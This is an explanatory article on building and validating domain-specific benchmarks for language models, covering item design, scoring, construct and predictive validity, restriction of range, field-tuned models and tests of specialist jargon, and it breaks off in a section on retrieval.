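# Benchmark datasets for specialist and industrial fields: why general tests fall short and how to build better ones

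## What a domain benchmark is made of

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers give it to several AI systems under the same conditions and compare the scores. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply. A general benchmark samples many subjects and yields one overall score, while a domain benchmark covers only the knowledge and tasks of one field or industry, such as power engineering, telecoms or oil production.

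People usually turn to a domain benchmark to decide whether a model is good enough for a particular kind of work. EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, argues in the EPRI Journal that public benchmarks mostly cover academic subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. They rarely reflect the equipment limits, protection systems and regulations that a utility's engineers deal with every day.

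### One item taken apart

Benchmark builders call a single question or task an item. Here is an invented one for drilling engineers. A slanted well is 4,000 metres long, and its bottom lies 3,000 metres below the surface. Drilling mud with a density of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre fills the well. What pressure does the mud exert at the bottom: 3.6, 29.4, 35.3 or 47.1 megapascals?

The prompt is the question plus instructions on how to answer. For multiple-choice tests, the prompt published in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* requires the model to end its response with a line such as "Answer: A". Supplied material is whatever else the model receives. In this item it is three numbers, and in others it is a drawing, a rule book or a folder of several thousand files.

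A benchmark scores each response against a reference answer. For the well, the reference answer is 35.3 megapascals, which is density times gravity times vertical depth. Each wrong option corresponds to a mistake: 47.1 comes from using the length of the hole instead of its vertical depth, 29.4 from using the density of fresh water, and 3.6 from leaving out gravity. Options written this way show the builder which mistake a model probably made, as well as its score.

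The next component is the scoring rule, which turns a response into points. A short program can score multiple-choice questions. Artificial Analysis's program searches the response for "Answer:" and a letter, and tries eight other patterns if that fails. It takes the last match, so a model that corrects itself partway through is scored on its final choice. For free-text answers, a second language model judges whether the response matches the reference answer. It is instructed not to attempt the problem itself.

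Last, someone has to average the points. If a model makes $k$ attempts over the whole benchmark, and $p_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the usual score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

A hundred tasks with five attempts each give $k = 500$. Other averages are possible, and the choice can greatly change a model's score. On VIALS-AA, a set of questions about scientific images, Artificial Analysis counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right in all three attempts. A model that was right two times out of three on every item would score 67% by the usual formula and zero by this one. EPRI runs each model three times and reports the median. Its difficulty-weighted scores count a hard question three times as much as an easy one.

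### Closed-book and open-book

In a closed-book test the model answers from its training alone, while in an open-book test it also has documents or a search tool. EPRI (2026) used both to measure how much search adds. Models first answered a large set of multiple-choice questions about the power sector without tools, then answered the same questions with web search. In a third phase, EPRI rewrote some of the questions to require short written answers, again with and without search. Models scored higher on multiple choice than on the written answers, so a multiple-choice score alone may overstate what a model can do.

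Humanity's Last Exam, a general benchmark of very hard academic questions, took the opposite approach. According to the data company Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the team flagged every question that a model got right with search tools and wrong without them, then checked those questions by hand and removed the ones that were easy to find online. That makes sense for a test of rare expert knowledge, but in a domain benchmark the same rule would remove much of the job being tested. Engineers look things up all day, and finding the right table in the right edition of a standard is part of their skill.

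A middle course is to let the model search only a fixed collection. In τ³-Banking, a customer-support benchmark from the software company Sierra, agents search about 700 linked policy documents of a simulated bank. Unlike the web, this collection doesn't change, so scores from March and October remain comparable.

### General benchmarks and where they stand

Three general benchmarks come up constantly in discussions of AI progress. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, no longer separates the leading models, which score above 90% on it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, from its composite index because the best models scored too high for the test to tell them apart. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and the examples Riemer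 and Peter (2026) give range from Palmyrene tomb inscriptions to hummingbird tendons. A month after dropping GPQA, Artificial Analysis replaced this test in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which the best model then scored 68%.

Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and the leading models do worse on knowledge. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By mid-November a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The gap between reasoning and knowledge scores is one reason to test fields separately, because specialist work relies heavily on particular facts. Whether a general score measures ability in a given field (construct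 validity), or at least predicts it (predictive validity), is a separate empirical question.

### Four forms of item

The drilling question above is an exam question, the oldest and cheapest kind of test item. Universities and licensing boards have written thousands of them, and a program can mark them in seconds. In telecoms, TeleQnA is a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from research papers, standards and other technical sources. GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, includes it in the test suite it maintains. The drawback of multiple-choice questions is that people rarely choose from a list of answers at work.

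Other benchmark builders give the model a document and ask questions about it. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) describes DesignQA, a set of 1,449 questions based on the rule book of a student racing-car competition. A question may include an engineering drawing of part of the car, and the model has to work out whether the design complies with a given rule. Models of the time, including GPT-4o, had trouble even extracting the rules reliably.

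GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, applies the idea to 100 professional documents from ten fields, 4,592 pages in all. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. The best score in October 2026 was 33%, but a model can score that low while meeting most of the criteria. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the rest, would pass roughly a third of the tasks.

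Some benchmarks, such as AA-Briefcase and OpenAI's GDPval, contain work tasks that end in a deliverable. For AA-Briefcase, industry experts devised business projects that last several simulated weeks. A model might get a folder of chat exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers, and have to produce a pricing recommendation as a finished document. It has up to 500 turns, with no internet access and nobody to consult. Other language models then grade the files, partly with a rubric (a list of criteria that earn points) and partly by comparing two models' work side by side. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, the system used in chess. The rating compares models with each other but doesn't measure whether a client would have accepted the better model's work.

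Some work produces a result that a program can check. In τ²-Bench Telecom, a second language model plays a customer who complains that mobile data has stopped working. The model under test looks up the account, changes settings and tells the customer what to try. At the end, a program checks whether the data connection on the simulated phone works and does not grade the conversation.

Control code for factory machinery is another example. Anjum and colleagues describe LLM4PLC, a system in which a model writes code that must pass a grammar checker, a compiler and a verification tool. With feedback from these tools, the share of programs that passed rose from 47% to 72%. This kind of marking is fast and isn't affected by style, but it catches only the faults that someone has specified. GSMA's suite includes a related test, TeleYAML, on network configuration. GSMA took the scores as evidence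 that models handle language much better than structured configuration logic.

### Who builds them, and for which fields

Academics built many of the published domain benchmarks. They want results that others can reproduce, and they tend to use material that is easy to get, often exams and textbooks.

Industry bodies want to know what their members can safely use. EPRI had specialists write and review questions across 35 areas of the power sector, partly to show utilities where expert oversight remains essential. GSMA's *Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks* page describes a scheme in which telecom operators submit real use cases and experts turn them into tests. GSMA also hopes the results will help developers build models specialised for telecoms.

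AI laboratories use benchmarks to find weaknesses and to present their products. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* opens with several scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Laboratories also build their own domain tests. OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with a physician-written rubric.

Data vendors such as Surge AI and Scale AI sell those laboratories expert-written material for improving their models, so a test on which every leading model does badly is good advertising for the vendors, though it may still be a good test. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* a top score of 12% when the benchmark launched in November 2026. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, made the 206 tasks with 14 specialist data companies (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

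Which fields get a benchmark also depends on the builder's purpose. Kan and colleagues chose chip design, finance, law, biology and a few others for GDPx because they expect AI revenue to concentrate there. They left out government, real estate and insurance, so GDPx is of little use to someone who buys supplies for a city council. Wider surveys find benchmarks in many fields. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into general ones, domain-specific ones and ones for targets such as safety or the ability to act as an agent. Within engineering alone, Anjum and colleagues list tests on factory manuals, supply chains and the code that drives 3D printers. They also cite GPT-4's low accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of finance questions, as a sign that general models falter on specialist material.

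### PetroBench

Petroleum engineering had no broad benchmark until 2026. *PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 1,200 questions drawn from university finals, textbooks, online documents and professional qualification exams. There are 300 each of multiple choice, true/false, term definition and short answer, spread over drilling, production and reservoir engineering. Every item is an exam question, and the models answered without tools.

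To clean the collection, the team scored each candidate question for quality and removed any that scored below 0.6. Clarity and completeness counted for half the score, relevance to petroleum work for a quarter, and not duplicating other questions for a quarter. The team then ran several models on the multiple-choice and true/false questions and sent any that the models consistently got wrong to a panel of specialists, in case the answer key was wrong. This step catches bad answer keys, but it also tends to flag the hardest valid questions.

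Eight models of early 2026, all since superseded, took the test. These are the results for four of them, along with the marks that the human-written reference answers received:

| | Short answer (of 10) | Definition (of 10) | Multiple choice | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 6.47 | 6.78 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8.01 | 7.83 | 62.3% | 74.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 7.75 | 8.14 | 65.3% | 70.3% |
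| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 8.18 | 8.34 | 54.7% | 70.3% |
| Grok-4.2 | 8.18 | 7.30 | 28.0% | 63.3% |

The top row is odd because the two language models that marked the written answers scored the reference answers below all eight models' short answers and six of the eight models' definitions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judges being shown the models' reasoning, whereas the reference answers contain only conclusions. They also concede that such judges may favour length, structure and fluent wording. Under either explanation, a score of 8.18 does not mean that Claude or Grok explains reservoir physics better than the textbook. The weights in the short-answer formula mistakenly add up to 0.95, so a flawless answer earns 9.5 instead of 10.

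The multiple-choice and true/false scores are more reliable, once corrected for guessing. If a model knows a share $x$ of the true/false answers and guesses the rest at random, it scores $x + (1-x)/2$ on average, so Gemini-3-Pro's 74.3% implies that it knew about 49%. Its 62.3% on multiple choice implies about 50%, if those questions have four options. The best all-round model of the eight therefore knew roughly half the answers, although the team labelled almost all the questions basic or intermediate.

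Drilling was the weakest subject. Kimi-K2.5 got 65 of the 100 multiple-choice questions right, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 23 and Grok-4.2 got 11. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible reason: drilling knowledge consists largely of tool parameters, procedure codes and clauses of standards, which are rare in the general text that models train on. They add that Grok reasons too long about the wrong options. But random guessing among four options would get about 25 questions right, and Grok's much lower score could also come from a fault in how the model formatted its answers or how a program read them. The reported scores also contain an inconsistency, since GPT-5.4's three subject scores for multiple choice add up to 141 but its printed total is 125.

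## How well general scores predict performance in a specialist field

A utility company choosing between two models may know only how they scored on general benchmarks. Whether those scores help depends on two properties that psychologists named in the 1950s. Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability that the test's makers say it measures. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance on another task.

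Predicting performance is different from measuring ability. A model's release date predicts its scores on almost any benchmark because newer models are usually better, but it doesn't measure any ability. A set of school arithmetic problems may measure arithmetic very well and still give little idea whether a model can price a bond. A score that predicts drilling performance is enough for someone who only wants to pick the best model for drilling, but someone deciding which drilling tasks to keep away from the model needs a score that measures drilling ability.

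Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity, and the same kinds apply easily to a domain benchmark. A petroleum test, for example, should cover all the important parts of petroleum work, with items that resemble what engineers do. Its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other petroleum tests than with scores on history tests.

### What benchmark builders do about validity

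Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how far published benchmarks support the claims people make with them. They started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading AI conferences up to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that did not introduce a benchmark of language models' abilities, which left 522. A group of 29 experts read these and kept 445. For each of the 445, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions.

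| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

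The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The row about realistic settings bears most directly on prediction. More than two thirds of the builders never compared their scores with performance in a setting closer to real use, so their papers don't show whether a high score carries over. The choice of items adds to the problem. About an eighth of the benchmarks took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27% took some of their items from such datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well it handles harder numbers. A drilling exam written for students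 with pocket calculators could mislead in the same way.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, sample tasks representatively, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse errors and justify their claim that the benchmark is valid. Measuring only the intended ability is hard because every item also tests reading, following instructions and formatting an answer. They suggest testing those skills separately and allowing retries when the format is wrong. These steps would have shown whether formatting caused Grok-4.2's very low drilling score on PetroBench.

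They also discuss GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which they judge generally valid as a test of grade-school maths but less clearly valid when people cite it as evidence of logical reasoning. So a score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support.

The review covers peer-reviewed papers at mainstream AI conferences and leaves out benchmarks from companies and specialist venues. This matters for industry because the review would have excluded tests such as EPRI's power-sector questions and GSMA's telecom suite.

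### The argument against general scores

People who build domain benchmarks usually give some version of this argument:

1. General tests contain little of a field's content and few of its forms of task.
2. Models with equal general scores differ within the field.
3. So a general score cannot choose a model for that field.

It is largely true that general tests leave out specialist content. MMLU, for example, has no section on petroleum engineering and contains only multiple-choice questions. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate test questions by the abilities they demand, add that relying on an overall score means assuming that the mix of questions in the test matches the mix of work in use. That was reasonable when each AI system did one job, but people now use the same model for contracts, code and customer complaints.

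However, a test can predict performance in a field even if it contains nothing from that field. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that people's general intelligence, as psychologists measure it, strongly predicts how well they do in many kinds of jobs, although the tests contain puzzles and vocabulary and nothing about the jobs. If AI models resembled people in this way, a good general score would be enough to choose a model for a refinery. The argument for specialist benchmarks therefore depends on whether models with equal general scores perform differently within a field.

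### Equal scores, unequal work

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. At that pace, three points correspond to about two months of progress.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and scored the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The October round covered six models and eleven tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%. One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes was to set the output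 limit too low in a pilot experiment, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

The two models also had almost the same general score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. So in October, the two were close both on the index and at Epoch's work.

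A month later, Hong (2026) found a different result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested the two companies' next models. They again roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither model met the standard for an employee on any task.

The November gap is the clearest recent case of models with equal general scores performing very differently on specialist work, but it comes from one small organisation. On a test with only eleven tasks, as in October, failing two completely would lower a model's score by 18 points. However, people graded the output by hand against a standard they use every day, which few benchmarks can do.

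A difference in a model's performance between fields is more convincing when separate testers find it. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software engineering part, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. In late November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their GDPx benchmark but found it weak at software engineering. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same weakness appeared with different tasks, testers and versions of the model.

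In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Enterprise Benchmarks* (2025), Zhang, Takeuchi and colleagues, most of them at IBM, tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 on 27 public datasets from finance, law, climate and cybersecurity. Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, came first of six at summarising general news and last at summarising legal text. The models are long out of date, but the result shows that a model's rank on general text can fail to predict its rank on specialist text.

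The same results contain evidence against it. Llama 3.1 70B, by far the largest of the six models tested in English, scored highest on seven of the ten finance tasks, including classifying headlines and answering questions about tables of figures. Choosing the largest model would have worked well for finance.

### One factor behind most scores

Several groups have found that benchmarks have a great deal in common. The usual method comes from intelligence testing. With 19 models and five tests, for example, researchers rescale each test's scores to a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 5, then find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. That sum would capture about a fifth of the total variance, or somewhat more by chance, if the tests were unrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

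Krakauer did this with 19 models and five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The best sum captured 90% of the variance (4.5 out of 5), compared with the usual 40% to 60% in human intelligence tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied a related technique to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. Epoch AI used a simpler method, comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, only slightly lower than the 0.79 for pairs within a category.

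If a coding benchmark and a science benchmark rank models in much the same order, a petroleum benchmark may well do the same. Such agreement is serious evidence against the idea that each field needs its own test.

Other results weaken that inference. Krakauer cites a 2024 analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor explained 66% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac also needed a separate factor that mixed reading and writing with domain-specific knowledge. That second factor would worry someone in a specialist field. The leaderboard analysis in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor, but tests with similar content, such as two sets of mathematics questions, remain correlated after accounting for it. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores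 = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main pattern left after the general factor separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest.

The benchmarks in these analyses are also nearly all general, so a factor they share may not extend to other kinds of test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave recent models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic puzzle in which one completes a grid of shapes. The models' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks.

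Models can differ considerably in a specialist field even when a general factor explains 75% of the variance in their scores. Suppose that scores on a field test have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models. The variance is then 400, of which the general factor accounts for 300 and everything else for 100, so the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 10 points, half the original spread. For two models with the same general ability, the difference between their field scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100+100}$, or about 14 points, so a 17-point gap would be quite ordinary. The evidence for a common factor is therefore compatible with the evidence for differences between tied models.

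### Restriction of range

The figures of 75% and 90% also come from very mixed groups of models. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the reasoning models of late 2024 and after. He points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which raises all the correlations. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* includes a similar warning that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

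General scores predict specialist performance less well among the three or four recent models a buyer compares than across models of widely varying ability. Psychologists call this restriction of range. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball much better in the whole population than among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

To see why, write a model's field score as $F = G + e$, where $G$ is the score one would expect from its general ability and $e$ is everything else. If the two are independent, the squared correlation between $G$ and $F$ is

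$$r^2 = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the two parts. With the numbers above, $r^2$ is 300/400 and $r$ is 0.87 across all models. Now keep only five leading models, whose expected scores have a standard deviation of, say, 3 points. The other part is as large as before, so $r^2$ falls to 9/109 and $r$ to 0.29. Nothing about the test or the models has changed except which models are in the comparison.

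The summarisation results from Zhang and colleagues show the effect in real data. The table gives the ranks of six models on general news, financial text and legal text, where $d$ is the difference between the news and financial ranks.

| Model | General | Finance | $d$ | $d^2$ | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
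| Granite 3 8B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The two weakest models on the general ranking were also the two weakest for finance, but the ranking did not predict the order of the other four. For all six models, the squared differences add up to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/210 = 0.71$, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73. Without Phi-3.5-mini, the weakest on general text, the other five keep their order and the squared differences still add up to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. Without Mistral 7B as well, $\rho = 1 - 60/60 = 0$.

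With only six models, even a correlation of 0.71 could be chance, since the usual 5% significance test requires 0.89. The measurements are also rough, because Zhang and colleagues used only 54 news articles for the general test and scored each summary by how closely its wording followed a human-written one. The models ranked second, third and fourth scored 0.276, 0.273 and 0.270, so their order is close to arbitrary. But buyers comparing models at the top of a leaderboard also face small gaps and noisy measurements.

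The general ranking matches the legal column less well. The squared rank differences add up to 48, which gives $\rho = -0.37$. More than half of that sum comes from Flan-UL2, which ranks first on the general texts and last on the legal ones. Part of its fall may come from the set-up, because the models saw five worked examples before the general and financial texts and none before the legal ones. Without Flan-UL2, the correlation for the remaining five models is still only 0.1.

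Studies of newer models point the same way, though again with small samples. Krakauer split his models by period and compared their scores on four tests. The best weighted sum of those scores explained 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but 64% among the four newest. Random numbers for four models and four tests would typically give more than 50%, so the 64% is weak evidence that the newest models' scores share a common factor, and equally weak evidence that the factor has broken up. Saturation also weakens correlations, because once every leading model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

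*DEPART* (2026), an analysis of tests in many languages, found a larger gap between average and specific performance. In reasoning, a model's overall level typically differed from the mean by about 6 percentage points, and its score on any particular benchmark typically differed from what that level would suggest by a further 12 points. If both deviations follow a bell curve, the better of two models on average scores higher on a given benchmark only about 64% of the time.

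General scores can be used to choose a model when the candidates are far apart. In the invented example, a model whose expected field score is 30 points higher turns out better in the field about 98% of the time, but a model with a 3-point lead is better only about 58% of the time. It therefore makes sense to use general scores to draw up a shortlist and a field test to choose from it. If only one affordable model is good enough in general, a field test won't help with the choice, but it may still show which tasks the model should not be given.

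### Models tuned to one field

A general score may be least informative about models trained further on one field's data. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low on its index and still be very capable in their domain. If such models regularly beat the general ones there, anyone who chose from the top of a general leaderboard would miss the best candidates.

The older evidence is mixed. IBM trained its Granite models partly on financial textbooks, company filings and legal material. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Granite 3 came first on one of the two legal summarisation tasks and tied for first on the other, which they suggest may be due to its training data. But it came first on only one of the ten finance tasks, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such specialisation, came first on seven.

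*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for tuning. The researchers work at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, and did the study with Thinking Machines, an AI company. Both organisations had reasons to want the tuned model to perform best. It was built with Tinker, a model-tuning service that Thinking Machines sells, and Thinking Machines published the results on its own site in June 2026.

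The six tasks came from investors' daily reading. In three of them, the model had to judge whether a document was relevant, for example whether a central bank paper hinted at the direction of interest rates. In the other three, it had to find where the useful part of a research report or email ended and the boilerplate began. Bridgewater's investors supplied the correct answers and expected at least 80% accuracy before trusting a system in their daily work.

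Su and colleagues first gave five general models a plain description of each task. Then they gave them instructions written by experts, who also reframed some of the tasks. A news story about a small company going public, for instance, is financially relevant but of no interest to an investor who studies whole economies. Models did better when they could label such a story "relevant but uninteresting". These are the average accuracies over the six tasks:

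| Model | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Better instructions raised scores by 24 to 32 points, while the best and worst models were never more than 5 points apart. The ranking also changed, as Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from first with the plain prompt to last with the expert one, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from last to second. A field benchmark can also mislead about performance in that field, since a firm that compared the models on its own documents but with hasty instructions could have chosen the wrong one.

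None of the five reached 80%, and automatic methods for improving the prompts didn't help further. Su and colleagues then tuned an open model on examples that experts had labelled. They report that it was more accurate than every general model they tested and cost much less. They explain that investors can't put all of their judgement into written instructions, but a model can learn some of it from examples.

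That explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours the tuned model, which learned from the judgements of Bridgewater's investors and was scored on how well it agreed with those same investors. That is the right test for Bridgewater, which wants a system that shares its investors' taste. A bank with other interests might label the story about the small company differently, and would need its own examples to get the same benefit. The general models in the test date from February to May 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, though Su and colleagues saw little progress between releases on these tasks. GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate.

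## Jargon, rules and the knowledge behind them

Bridgewater's investors used the ordinary word "relevant" in a particular sense. When people complain that a model doesn't understand a field's jargon, they may mean that it misreads a word like "relevant", a technical term missing from its training data, a part number, or a plain phrase whose meaning depends on a regulation. Each problem needs a different fix, so a single "terminology" score gives developers little help in choosing one.

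### Four kinds of jargon

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) describes two kinds of medical jargon. Doctors coined some terms for technical use, such as "hydromyelia", a widening of the canal inside the spinal cord. Other terms are everyday words with a special sense. In a health record, for example, "tears" may be rips in a muscle. Drillers also give everyday words special senses. A "kick" is a flow of oil, gas or water from the rock into the well, and a "fish" is a piece of equipment lost down the hole. Everyday words are riskier because a model can read a sentence fluently in the wrong sense and give an answer that doesn't reveal the mistake.

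The form of a drawing number or an in-house abbreviation gives little or no clue to its meaning, so a model must have seen it before or look it up. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) describes a small model that sorts users' requests into categories. Its developers varied the wording of the category names during training, and the model got better at handling unfamiliar words but not abbreviations or codes.

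Some terms also come with a rule. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a benchmark of the rules that Australian clinicians must follow, includes a question about a clinic that wants to quote three genuine, unpaid Google reviews on its website. Under Australian law a health service may not advertise with testimonials, and the maximum penalty for an individual is A$60,000. A glossary would not have helped the clinic, because everyone there knows what a testimonial is.

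Wang and colleagues suspected that gaps in models' knowledge, mostly of identifiers and rules, caused the low drilling scores on PetroBench. If they are right, a model could know all the drilling vocabulary and still do badly.

### A general model and a medical one

Keng and Sun built two tests from README, a collection of terms found in patients' health records. Experts had marked the terms that someone with no more than a seventh-grade education would find hard. Each term comes with the sentence it appeared in and a definition from a standard medical vocabulary.

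After removing duplicates, Keng and Sun compared each medical definition with the word's non-medical definitions in Wiktionary, using a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning. They counted an entry as jargon if its medical definition was far from all the everyday ones, which gave 5,977 jargon entries and 2,095 others.

In the understanding test, the model sees a term in a sentence and chooses among five definitions. The four wrong definitions are the closest in meaning to the right one, excluding near-duplicates, so for "aorta" they all describe other blood vessels. In the identification test, the model decides whether a term in a sentence is medical jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the items are jargon.

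The tests were run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical. Llama is a general model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and UltraMedical is a version of Llama trained further on medical text.

| | Understanding (1,495 items, chance 20%) | Identification (2,990 items, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) |
| Medical model | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

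The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance in the choice of items. The two models' intervals overlap on understanding, and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun dropped the instruction to act as a clinical assistant, so the models are about equal on that task. On identification, the general model led by 4 to 9 points under all five wordings of the prompt.

The models made opposite mistakes. One model was right and the other wrong on 565 identification items. In 563 of these, the medical model answered "jargon" and the general model answered "not jargon"; the medical model was right on 196 and the general model on 367. The medical model wrongly flagged words such as "elevated" and "vaccination", while the general model missed "dressings" on a surgical wound and "compression" as a treatment for vein disease. Keng and Sun suppose that the general model took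 "dressings" in the culinary sense, but the models only chose between two letters, so their answers can't confirm this. Keng and Sun also found that the medical model was overconfident, because its accuracy was lower than its confidence on the answers it was most sure of.

These counts cover only the disagreements. The overall scores imply that both models also failed the same 1,035 or so items, just over a third of the test, and errors in the answer key may explain some of these failures. Experts had originally marked every "non-jargon" entry as hard for lay readers. Each was reclassified because its medical definition resembled a Wiktionary definition that had no technical label, which could happen to an obscure term if a volunteer forgot to add the label.

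Keng and Sun then examined the models' 1,056 components, whose contributions add up to the output. Largely the same components mattered for jargon in the general and medical models. Medical training had changed how much they contributed, and a few now favoured the answer "jargon" too strongly. Reducing the contributions of those few raised the medical model's identification score from 53.1% to 56.1% and left its understanding score almost unchanged. Nine components of the general model were also among the best at spotting jargon in materials science, so part of the skill may not be specific to one field.

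These results come from one pair of small models, which differ in training data and method as well as in specialisation. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled medical version, but the attempt produced nothing reliable enough to use. Their result therefore shows only that buyers shouldn't assume medical training improves a model's grasp of terms, not that it harms it. The result is also consistent with Bridgewater's success, since UltraMedical learned from medical text in general and not from examples of the task it was tested on.

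If a terminology test contains only jargon, a model that treats every word in a clinical note as jargon gets full marks. The test therefore also needs to include ordinary words used in their ordinary sense.

### Finding specialist terms in documents

In an open-book test, a search engine usually selects the documents the model sees. Keyword search, most often with a formula called BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "what the rocket burns" to a passage about propellant even if they share no words, which keyword search can't.

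Kim (2026), in *STELLA*, compared the two on aerospace documents. He took 500 passages from NASA technical reports and had GPT-5 write two queries for each. One used the passage's technical terms, and the other described them without naming them. If the right passage comes at rank $r$ in the first ten results, the query scores

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

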